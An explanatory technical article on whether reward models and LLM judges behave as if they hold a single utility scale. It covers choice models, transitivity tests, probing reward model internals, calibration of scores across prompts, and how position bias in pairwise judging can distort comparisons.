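# Do reward models and AI judges compute a latent utility scale?

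## What would it mean for a judge to have an internal scale?

Reward models and large language model (LLM) judges are AI systems that evaluate the answers of other AI systems. A reward model gives an answer a number, which developers use to train a language model. Developers train the reward model itself on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to rate an answer or choose the better of two.

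Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Answer A is "Six minutes in boiling water, then one minute in cold water to stop the cooking." Answer B is "Six minutes." A judge receives the question and both answers and outputs A or B. Language models usually choose their output at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same judge with the same prompt may output A once and B the next time. In a hundred runs, it might choose A 73 times.

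The usual reading of such a record is that each answer has a hidden number, its latent utility, that A's number is higher than B's, and that the 27 choices of B are noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that this assumption underlies both reward modelling and evaluation by LLM judges. The assumption may be false. A judge could prefer A to B, B to a third answer C, and C to A, and no set of numbers would fit those preferences. Numbers could also fit the choices very well even though nothing inside the judge corresponds to them.

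Some uses of comparisons depend much more than others on the assumption that each item can be given a single number. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts chatbot arenas with reward modelling. In an arena, people compare the answers of competing chatbots. One analysis covered 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, an answer is typically compared with only one other answer, and only once. A set of N answers then yields only N/2 comparisons, and no three answers are all compared with one another, so the training data cannot contain a cycle. Developers therefore cannot use such data to check whether they were right to build a reward model that gives each answer a single number.

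### Order and distance

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) defines such a scale as one that allows any transformation that keeps the order, so 2, 1 and 0 can become 100, 1 and 0 without losing information. On an interval scale, which economists call cardinal, the differences between the numbers also have meaning. The only transformations allowed are multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If the scores 2, 1 and 0 for answers A, B and C form an interval scale, then A is better than B by as much as B is better than C.

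The economist Gérard Debreu worked out in the 1950s under what conditions an ordinal scale exists. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, give the version for countable sets: if preferences are complete and transitive, a utility function represents them. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For a finite set, we can build a utility function by giving each option the number of other options it beats. If A beats B, then by transitivity A also beats everything B beats, so A's count is higher by at least one. This method fails when three options form a cycle, because each beats exactly one other and the counts tie.

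If the list of options is endless, we can add them one at a time and give each new option a number between those of its neighbours in the ranking. This is always possible because there is another number between any two numbers. But when the options form a continuum, complete and transitive preferences may have no utility function that represents them. An example is ranking the points of a plane by their first coordinate and using the second only to break ties. This problem doesn't arise for texts, because all finite strings of characters can in principle be listed.

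Debreu's theorem about orderings yields only an ordinal scale, and economists argued for decades over whether choices could ever yield more. As Baccelli and Mongin recount, R. G. D. Allen held in 1935 that no act of choice expresses how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, and that only introspection or questioning could support such a claim. Baccelli and Mongin themselves cautiously defend the opposite view. One way to get distances out of choices is to look at how often a chooser picks each option. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, write P(a,b) for the probability of choosing a over b, and require of a utility function u that

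$$P(a,b) \ge P(c,d) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u(a)-u(b) \ge u(c)-u(d).$$

A more lopsided choice thus indicates a larger difference in utility. Because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), we can test the requirement by checking that whenever P(a,b) is at least P(c,d), P(a,c) is at least P(b,d). Davidson and Marschak call this the quadruple condition and show that, if the set of options has no gaps, it is also sufficient for a utility function to exist.

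The method fails when choices are certain. A person always takes six cents over five, and always takes a large sum over nothing, so the definition above would make the two differences equal, even though the second is clearly larger. The same problem arises for an LLM judge when a researcher turns off random sampling. The researcher then learns which option the judge prefers but not by how much, unless they read the probabilities directly from the model's output layer.

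Another way is to ask the model directly how much more one option is worth than another. Ford and colleagues ask for these differences in dollars and check that they add up. If one flight is worth 30 dollars more than a second, and the second is worth 20 dollars more than a third, the first must be worth 50 dollars more than the third. A model could rank all three flights consistently and still fail this check.

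Whether order is enough depends on the purpose. Sun and colleagues argue that order is enough for picking the best of several answers, because any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same answer.

### From scores to choice probabilities

To connect hidden scores with wavering choices one needs a rule about noise. The most common in AI work is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank players and teams. With scores r for two answers i and j,

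$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{1-P(i \succ j)} = r_i - r_j.$$

The left side of the last equation is the log-odds of preferring i to j, which the model sets equal to the difference between their scores.

Sun and colleagues explain what this implies about human annotators. Every answer has a fixed utility, which each annotator perceives with a personal bias. Each annotator always picks the answer that seems to them to have the higher utility, so the only randomness is in who does the comparing. If the biases are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail) of the same width for every answer, the formula results. Sun and colleagues add that the formula can also be derived by placing the randomness in the comparison itself. This second derivation suits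 an LLM judge better, because there is only one judge, whose verdicts on the same pair can vary.

The older Thurstonian model uses Gaussian noise. Each option has a mean μ and a variance σ², the chooser draws a value for each of the two options, and the higher draw wins:

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the draws are independent. In *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), researchers fitted this model to the choices of a language model, following a method of Mazeika and colleagues. They had the model choose between all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times per pair, and estimated a mean and a variance for every scenario. The separate variances matter. They allow for options about which a judge is erratic, something the Bradley–Terry model has no way to express.

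Differences between Bradley–Terry scores have meaning only within the logistic formula. The same model can be written with strengths u = e^r instead of scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 then become strengths of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give the same choice probabilities but are no longer equally spaced. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility function relatively cardinal if it has the uniqueness of an interval scale only for a given format of representation, and absolutely cardinal if it has that uniqueness without such a restriction. Bradley–Terry scores are relatively cardinal, so saying that answer A is "twice as far" from C as from B also means accepting the logistic formula.

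### Three answers, worked through

Suppose the question about the egg has a third answer, C, which is "Boil it until it is done." If the scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, then A and B differ by 1, and the judge chooses A over B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, which is odds of 2.72 to 1. It chooses B over C with the same probability. For A over C, the log-odds add to 1 + 1 = 2, so the odds multiply to 7.39 to 1 and the probability is 0.88. A Thurstonian model with equal variances, set to give 0.73 for the two smaller gaps, predicts 0.89 for A over C. It would take thousands of repetitions to tell the two models apart on this triple.

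If the judge still chooses A over B and B over C at a rate of 0.73 but chooses A over C less often than before, two conditions help to sort the cases. Weak stochastic transitivity holds if, whenever the judge usually chooses A over B and B over C, it also usually chooses A over C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that the judge then choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more one-sided of the other two choices.

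| A over C | Log-odds add up | Strong stochastic transitivity | Weak stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | yes | holds | holds |
| 0.80 | no | holds | holds |
| 0.60 | no | fails | holds |
| 0.40 | no | fails | fails |

If the probability of choosing A over C is 0.80, the log-odds are 1.39 rather than the 2 that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so the model is wrong. But Davidson and Marschak prove that for exactly three options, strong stochastic transitivity is necessary and sufficient for a utility function in their sense. So there is still a scale on which A, B and C are equally spaced and a larger difference goes with a more lopsided choice, but the curve that turns differences into probabilities is not logistic.

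The judge chooses A over C at a rate of 0.60, which is less often than it chooses A over B, even though it usually chooses B over C. A scale with the same noise on every option cannot produce this pattern. Chawla and colleagues describe strong stochastic transitivity as a property of all random utility models, but they use "random utility models" to mean models whose noise is independent and identically distributed.

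If the noise can differ between options, the condition can fail even when the choices come from a single scale. With means of 2, 1 and 0 again, and standard deviations of 1.15 for A and B and 7.8 for C, the Thurstonian formula gives 0.73 for A over B, 0.55 for B over C and 0.60 for A over C. A beats C less often than it beats B because C's draws vary so widely. Unequal noise still can't produce the table's row with 0.60, where both of the other comparisons are 0.73, because with Gaussian noise the probability that A beats C must be at least the smaller of the other two probabilities.

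At 0.40, the judge usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These majority choices form a cycle, so not even an ordinal scale fits them.

Cycles in a judge's choice probabilities are different from cycles in a single round of choices. A judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three options, and compares each pair once will still produce a cycle by chance in about one round in eight. Coin flips would produce one in four. A count of cycles, such as later studies report for LLM judges, therefore means little without knowing how many noise alone would produce.

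These tests also require each pair of answers to have a single choice probability. Davidson and Marschak assume that P(a,b) and P(b,a) sum to 1. If an LLM judge favours whichever answer comes first in the prompt, its probability of choosing A over B depends on their order, so a researcher has to average over both orders, or model the effect, before the tests make sense.

### Human choices

Psychologists ran such tests on people long before anyone ran them on language models. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. He showed the chances only as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. He expected some people to choose the higher payoff between neighbouring gambles, ignoring the small difference in chance, but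 to choose the better chance of winning when two gambles were far apart.

Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices fitted the expected pattern. Each of the eight then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student took the higher payoff in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between gambles with adjacent payoffs, yet chose the 5.00-dollar gamble over the 4.00-dollar one only 15 per cent of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. When the experimenter explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

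Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to inferring intransitive preferences from these frequencies. They imagine an academic who meets a student at one of three places on campus, and who always picks whichever of the two places on offer is nearer to that day's classroom. She ranks the places consistently on any given day, but the classroom changes from day to day, and over a term she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

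Their model accordingly has no error term. Every choice follows some strict ranking, and the ranking may change between one choice and the next. Such a mixture can break weak stochastic transitivity, but it has to respect a different limit,

$$P(A,B) + P(B,C) - P(A,C) \le 1.$$

For the bottom row of the table, the left side is 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.40 = 1.06, which is above 1, so no mixture of rankings can produce that cycle. A mixture could produce a cycle in which the last figure was 0.48 instead of 0.40. Figures of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.70 satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce them either.

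By this test, only one of Tversky's eight students significantly violated transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues ran their own version with three sets of gambles and 18 people who had not been preselected, and again found one person with significant violations. They also compared their test with simple counts of cyclic triples. The counts ranged from 0 to 55 among data sets compatible with their model, and were 29 and 46 in the two that significantly violated it.

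Their analysis preserves transitivity by dropping the assumption of a fixed ranking, so it is not evidence that people have one constant utility per option plus noise. It also hasn't settled whether people's choices are transitive. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, covering 116 people in all. They found strong statistical support for models that violate weak stochastic transitivity in 35 per cent of people, and support for models that also violate the mixture limit in 23 per cent. Intransitive choice seems to be a minority pattern that gambles of this kind bring out, and how common it appears depends a good deal on the statistical method.

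### Describing, reading and using a scale

Someone who follows the rule that Tversky had in mind compares two gambles chance with chance and payoff with payoff, without giving either gamble an overall value. If every difference in chance is large enough to count, that person's choices are still transitive, and an observer could compute a utility for each gamble from them. Similarly, an LLM judge that picks the more accurate of two answers, and the shorter one when they are about equally accurate, could make choices that fit a scale without ever giving an answer an overall score. Three claims about a judge therefore need separate evidence: that a scale describes its choices, that one can read a scale from its activations (the numbers that pass between the layers of the network), and that the judge uses a scale when it chooses.

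Behavioural evidence is enough to support the descriptive claim. A researcher needs repeated comparisons, in both orders, with enough overlap between pairs for cycles to be possible, and a fitted model that predicts comparisons it was not fitted to. *How AI Systems Think About Education* measures how often the fitted utilities predict the more frequent choice in a pair, and counts cycles in random triples. An ordinal scale could pass both checks, so to support an interval scale, the fitted model must also get the probabilities right. Chawla and colleagues state that their own work is descriptive. They claim that models behave as if they had preference orderings, without implying anything about mechanism. The descriptive claim is nearly trivial for a reward model, which outputs one number per answer by construction.

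To show that a scale is readable one has to look inside. The usual tool is a linear probe, a linear function that a researcher fits to a model's activations in order to predict some quantity. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers let two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks and turned the choices into one utility μ per task. They then fitted

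$$\hat{\mu} = w^{\top}x + b$$

to the activations x at the end of the user's turn. A probe of this kind can succeed for a dull reason. If a model likes poetry and dislikes spreadsheets, a probe that detects the topic will predict its utilities. It helps, then, to change the preferences and keep the tasks. The researchers prompted the models to play an evil persona, whose utilities ran roughly opposite to those of the normal assistant, and the probe from the normal assistant still predicted them. A pure topic detector would have got them backwards.

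A probe can accurately read information from a model's activations that the model may not use to produce its next output. Getting evidence that the model uses it requires changing the activations and observing the effect on behaviour. Steering does this by adding a direction to the activations, and activation patching does it by replacing activations in one run with those from another. In the same study, steering Gemma-3-27B along the probe's direction at the words describing a task strongly affected which task it completed.

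That is causal evidence, but it doesn't show that the model compares two values on a scale, because a push along some direction might just make a task more salient. If the model does use a scale, raising the value of answer A by a fixed amount should raise A's log-odds against B and against C equally. Lowering B's value by that amount should also raise A's log-odds against B by the same amount.

A judge may use an internal scale even when no scale fits its choices. For example, it might compute a value for each answer and then add a bonus to the one that comes first. A researcher who tested each pair in only one order could then find cycles in the judge's choices among answers of similar quality.

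## Does a reward model have a scale because it outputs one number?

Some scale always fits a reward model's choices, because developers build the model to output a number. They usually start from a language model, whose last layer gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. They remove that layer and put a single vector of weights in its place. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, gives the formula for the score of an answer y to a prompt x:

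$$r(x,y) = w^{\top}h(x,y) + b$$

Here h is the list of activations at the last token, w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. In the Skywork reward model that Nadaf studied, h and w have 4,096 entries each. The model multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products to get one number.

The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, state the standard loss for one pair, which training tries to make small:

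$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the annotator's choice. It is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

A developer compares two answers with a trained reward model by comparing their scores. Numbers are always ordered and their differences always add up, so a reward model passes every test of transitivity, weak or strong. A model with random weights would pass too. Even if annotators' choices formed cycles, the reward model trained on them would have none. The absence of cycles follows from the output format and is not evidence of what the model learned. Pairwise preference models, which take both answers as input together and output a probability,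 are not guaranteed to be transitive.

### What the loss leaves open

A reward model's scores can change a great deal without any change in the loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, give the short proof. Let c(x) be any quantity that depends only on the prompt, and add it to every score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

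The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so c(x) cancels. The two reward models therefore have the same loss, rank the answers to each prompt in the same order, and get the same accuracy on any benchmark that only compares answers to the same prompt.

Suppose a reward model gives the three answers about boiling an egg scores of 2, 1 and 0. For a second prompt, about the capital of Australia, it gives "Canberra" 5 and "Sydney" 3. The wrong answer "Sydney" scores higher than the best advice about eggs. If we subtract 4 from both scores for the second prompt, "Sydney" drops to −1, below the worst advice about eggs. This changes no comparison between answers to the same prompt, so both versions fit the training data equally well.

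Statisticians represent comparison data as a graph in which every item is a point and every comparison is a line. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), if the graph is connected, the data determine the scores once we fix a convention, such as making them sum to zero. The graph for reward-modelling data has at least one separate piece per prompt. A neural network still gives each prompt an overall score level, because it uses the same weights for all prompts, but that level depends on how the network generalises and has not been checked against any label. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly concludes that score comparisons are meaningful only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

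Developers could put answers to different prompts on a common scale by asking annotators to compare them. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason against this. They assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when two answers differ more in quality, and prove that, for a broad class of quality distributions, comparisons across prompts would then produce more accurate labels on average. It is less clear how an annotator should compare answers to unrelated questions, such as "Canberra" for a geography question and "six minutes in boiling water" for a cooking question.

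The unit of the scale is better determined than its zero point. Doubling all scores turns a predicted probability of 0.73 into 0.88, which raises the loss if annotators choose the higher-scored answer 73 per cent of the time. But annotators usually label each pair only once, so the network must infer these frequencies from similar pairs. If it can put every training pair in the right order, stretching all the scores always lowers the loss, so the data don't fix a unit. Some data sets also leave out how far apart the answers were rated. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that when developers convert ratings into pairs, answers rated 1 and 5 get the same label as answers rated 2 and 3.

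### Which uses need more than order

Sun and colleagues call a learned reward r̂ order-consistent with the true reward r if, for any two different combinations of prompt and answer,

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0.$$

In other words, r̂ is a strictly increasing function of r. They prove that a model whose order almost always matches noisy annotations will also mostly match the true order, provided that annotators are nearly always right on most pairs. One way to train such a model is with the Bradley–Terry loss. Another, proposed by Sun and colleagues, is to train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison, and to use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. This estimates something like the answer's chance of beating a random opponent, and the difference between two answers' scores need not match the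 log-odds that one beats the other.

Their definition also covers answers to different prompts, and training on pairs from the same prompt cannot guarantee that a reward model meets that part of it. Picking the best of several answers to one prompt doesn't require this.

In reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to raise the average score of its answers, so the sizes of score differences can matter. If answers A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, a model that always gives B averages 1, and so does a model that gives A half the time and C half the time. If A scores 10 instead, the order is the same but the second model averages 5. If training continued until the model always gave the top-scoring answer, only order would matter. In practice, developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its starting behaviour, so it ends up giving a mixture of answers, and the sizes of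 the score differences affect that mixture. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt still makes no difference, because every answer gains equally.

| Use of the score | What has to be meaningful |
|---|---|
| Picking the best answer to one prompt | order within the prompt |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift | differences within the prompt |
| Treating the margin between two answers as confidence | the probabilities that the differences imply |
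| Selecting training data from many prompts | order across prompts |
| Accepting or blocking an answer at a fixed score | the level of a single score |

The Bradley–Terry loss does not directly address the last two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration step for the last, such as when a company uses the score to decide whether an answer is safe enough to show.

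### Are levels comparable across prompts?

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the overall score levels that reward models give to different prompts are meaningful. They took 378 prompts, each with four answers, from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored all the answers, and the researchers kept the top 30 per cent for each model. These answers had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection.

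They then removed the levels by having two small language models write twelve more answers to each prompt and subtracting the average score of those twelve from the scores of the original four. This didn't change the order of the answers within any prompt. The average rating of the selected answers still fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. This means the levels had contained information about which prompts had received better answers. For the three models trained only on pairs, the rating fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points, at least as much as for most of the models trained on ratings. So a reward model can learn useful levels even when its loss doesn't depend on them.

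The levels also vary much more from prompt to prompt than human ratings do. On a second data set, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in the reward models' scores, but for almost none of the variation in human ratings. The freedom in the Bradley–Terry loss can't be the only cause, because some of the six models were trained on ratings, and two LLM judges that rated answers directly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, had shares of 46 and 50 per cent.

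A cut-off score did not transfer well between datasets either. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30 per cent of the answers to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35 per cent of the answers to the other half, but 46 to 60 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect better answers, since the answers in HelpSteer2 come from different sources.

Developers can train a reward model to give each prompt's answers a more accurate average score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on HelpSteer ratings with each prompt's correct average rating as a target for its average score, with those averages shuffled among prompts, or with no target for the average. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with the correct averages selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the model with no target. Yet the model with no target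 was slightly better at ordering answers to the same prompt, with an accuracy of 76.1 per cent against 75.3. A developer who chose between them using a benchmark that only compares answers to the same prompt would have picked the worse model for selecting data.

### Are margins calibrated?

A reward model is calibrated if the choices to which it gives a probability of 73 per cent are right about 73 per cent of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues tested this in *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the best of four answers. They turned the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. They then grouped the predictions by probability and measured how far each group's average prediction was from its actual success rate.

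Models with small calibration errors also tended to be accurate, but the rankings by calibration and by accuracy did not match perfectly. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting answers that miss the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in those last two areas a small error can make an answer completely wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less well. Their test relies on the benchmark's label for which answer is best, so a model could pass it and still wrongly estimate how often people would prefer one acceptable answer to another.

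*WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on signs of user satisfaction in real conversations. When the researchers discarded pairs of responses with small margins, meaning small differences in score, accuracy on the remaining pairs rose, so the margin is a useful sign of confidence. However, they fitted a logistic curve with two adjustable parameters to turn margins into probabilities. These results support ranking pairs by margin more than they support reading a raw margin as log-odds.

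Calibrating single scores seems to need labels that comparisons don't supply. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to give each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. Some of the training answers were also labelled good, normal or bad. The calibration error for these three quality levels was 5.2 per cent when the model was trained with the labels and 10.6 per cent without them. On 200 answers that experts had picked as clearly good or clearly bad, training with the labels moved the scores of good answers towards 7 to 9 and those of bad answers towards 1 to 3.

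### Where in the network the score arises

The formula for the score guarantees a single number at the end of the network, but earlier layers may or may not compute anything like an overall value. Nadaf built a software library, reward-lens, to look for where the score originates, and applied it to two reward models with 32 layers each. Skywork has the standard single vector, while ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues built, first predicts 19 separate ratings. Nadaf tested each model on about 695 answer pairs from RewardBench, an earlier benchmark: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

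Each layer adds its output to a running total of activations, and the head computes the score from the total after the last layer. Nadaf applied the head after every layer and recorded the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. In Skywork, the gap first reached half its final size at a depth of 0.90 to 0.93, where 1 is the end of the network. In ArmoRM, it did so earlier, at 0.64 to 0.78 on average, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair.

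Nadaf reads the Skywork result as consistent with a single preference mechanism that the network assembles near the output. But the method only measures along w, a direction the model doesn't need to use until the end. A middle layer could encode an evaluation in another direction, and later layers could then rotate it into line with w. ArmoRM has no single w, so Nadaf used the average of its 19 vectors. That approximation may partly explain why ArmoRM's depths are more scattered.

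Each layer adds to the running total through two components, an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The score is exactly the sum of what all 64 components contribute in the direction of w, plus a contribution from the input and the constant b. By this measure, called linear attribution, the last layers contribute the most. The final MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness in both models.

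Nadaf used activation patching to measure each component's causal effect, replacing its output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected answer and recording how much the score changed. Attribution did not predict these effects. The mean rank correlation between components' attributions and their patching effects was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the final MLP had the largest attribution, 5.60 points, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points.

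Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating when one late component changes. That can't fully explain the result for the final MLP, because only a normalisation step and the head come after it. The final MLP may instead add about the same amount to both answers' scores. Its attribution on either answer would then be large, but swapping its output on one answer for its output on the other would change little. The first MLP's large effect is less surprising, since everything later in the network depends on how the first layer processes the words.

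Low correlations of this kind can't settle whether the model computes a unified value, because the two rankings could disagree whether or not it does. Suppose Skywork computed one overall value in its middle layers and the later layers only passed it on. Attribution would give the later layers high scores, while patching would show large effects in earlier layers. If the model instead ran dozens of separate checks, for accuracy, tone, length and so on, and added them up only at the head, patching early layers would still have a large effect, because all the checks depend on them. The correlations, which range from −0.445 to +0.125, also come from only one pair for each of three categories in each model. They are good evidence against treating a component's direct contribution as its causal importance, but weak evidence about anything more specific.

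### Several criteria behind one score

ArmoRM shows that a reward model's single number can combine several criteria. Wang and colleagues froze an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted a linear layer on its last activations to predict 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They used data sets in which people or models had rated answers on those criteria. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each to remove the correlation. A small second network takes only the prompt as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected ratings.

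Suppose there are only two criteria, and answer P is rated 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness, while answer Q is rated 0.5 and 0.8. For a question about drug doses, the weights might be 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness, so P would score 0.75 and Q 0.59. For a question about eggs, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.9, so an answer with P's ratings would score 0.45 and one with Q's ratings would score 0.77. One point of score therefore represents a different mix of safety and helpfulness for each question.

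Within a prompt, ArmoRM's choices are still transitive because its weights are fixed before it scores any answer. If the weights depended on which two answers were being compared, its choices could form cycles. Tversky's students produced cycles in much this way, because their rule for choosing between two gambles depended on how close the gambles were. A model can therefore have several criteria and still have a scale, as long as it trades them off at the same rate across comparisons.

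ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the Bradley–Terry model it was built on scored 83.6. Wang and colleagues kept that model frozen, so its activations must already have contained information about quality that its single score left out. That information was readable, but the result doesn't show that the original model used separate criteria to produce its score.

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model, SARM, in which the criteria do enter the score directly. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes activations as a combination of a few features out of a very large set, on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. They then discarded the later layers and attached the scoring head to the features, so that the score is

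$$r(x,y) = \sum_i z_i w_i,$$

where z is how strongly each feature is active and w is its weight. In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the autoencoder has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The researchers trained SARM on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and had GPT-4o describe the features from examples of text that activated them. A feature for calculations and programming received a positive weight, as did one for ethical considerations, while features for offensive language and for harmful advice received negative ones.

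SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for the Skywork model that Nadaf studied, so computing the score as a sum of features did not reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. The scores of good answers to safety prompts rose, while the scores of all other answers hardly moved. By the formula, changing a weight changes the score wherever the feature is active, so this result shows that the feature was active mainly on the answers its description would suggest. But SARM is a new model with a head designed to add up features. Its success shows that a sum of separate criteria can produce a good score, but not that Skywork's score arises in the same way.

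## How does the order of presentation distort a comparison?

A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect its scores. An LLM judge reads both answers in one prompt, so their order can affect its choice. Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of its position in the prompt.

A simple model of this bias adds a bonus b to the log-odds of whichever answer stands in the favoured slot. Suppose the judge favours the first slot. If s(A,B) is the log-odds that it chooses the first answer when A comes first and B second, then

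$$s(A,B) = (r_A - r_B) + b, \qquad s(B,A) = (r_B - r_A) + b.$$

For a judge that favours the second slot, b is negative. If A scores one point higher than B and the bonus is 1.5, the judge chooses A with probability 0.92 when A comes first, but only 0.38 when B comes first. A benchmark that always showed the better answer first would make this judge look very accurate. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found this flaw in the data of CALM, a collection of bias tests for LLM judges, and shuffled the answers before using it.

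### A cycle from a perfect scale

Position bias can produce a cycle even if the judge's scores are consistent. Suppose A, B and C score 1, 0.5 and 0, the bonus for the first slot is again 1.5, and a researcher shows A before B, B before C, and C before A. The judge then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because the bonus raises C's score to 1.5, above A's 1.

| Shown first | Shown second | Score difference | Log-odds with bonus | Probability that the first answer wins |
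|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| B | C | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| C | A | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The judge usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. With random sampling turned off, it would produce this cycle every time.

The same judge would look transitive if the researcher showed C before B, B before A, and C before A. It would rank C above B and B above A, the reverse of its own scores. So if each pair appears in only one order, the presence or absence of cycles is weak evidence about whether the judge has a scale. If the researcher randomized the order of each pair and turned sampling off, this judge would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, the same rate as coin flips.

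### Separating content from order

The remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders. Half the difference between the two log-odds isolates content, and half their sum isolates order:

$$\frac{s(A,B) - s(B,A)}{2} = r_A - r_B, \qquad \frac{s(A,B) + s(B,A)}{2} = b.$$

For A and B in the table, the log-odds are 2 with A first and 1 with B first. Half the difference is 0.5, the true gap between the scores, and half the sum is 1.5, the bonus. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result and points out that judging a pair in only one order cannot separate the gap from the bonus. Because many judges output only a verdict, not log-odds, the paper estimates the bonus from verdicts on many pairs, each judged in both orders.

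A more common remedy is to average the probabilities from the two orders. This always keeps the direction of the preference but shrinks its size. For a score difference of 1 and a bonus of 1.5, the average of 0.92 and 0.38 is 0.65, whereas a judge without position bias would choose A with a probability of 0.73. A probability of 0.65 corresponds to a score difference of only 0.62. A true difference of 3 would become 2.2, so the shrinkage is not proportional. The averaged probabilities therefore don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, even if the judge follows that model in each order. Averaging log-odds is better for obtaining an interval scale.

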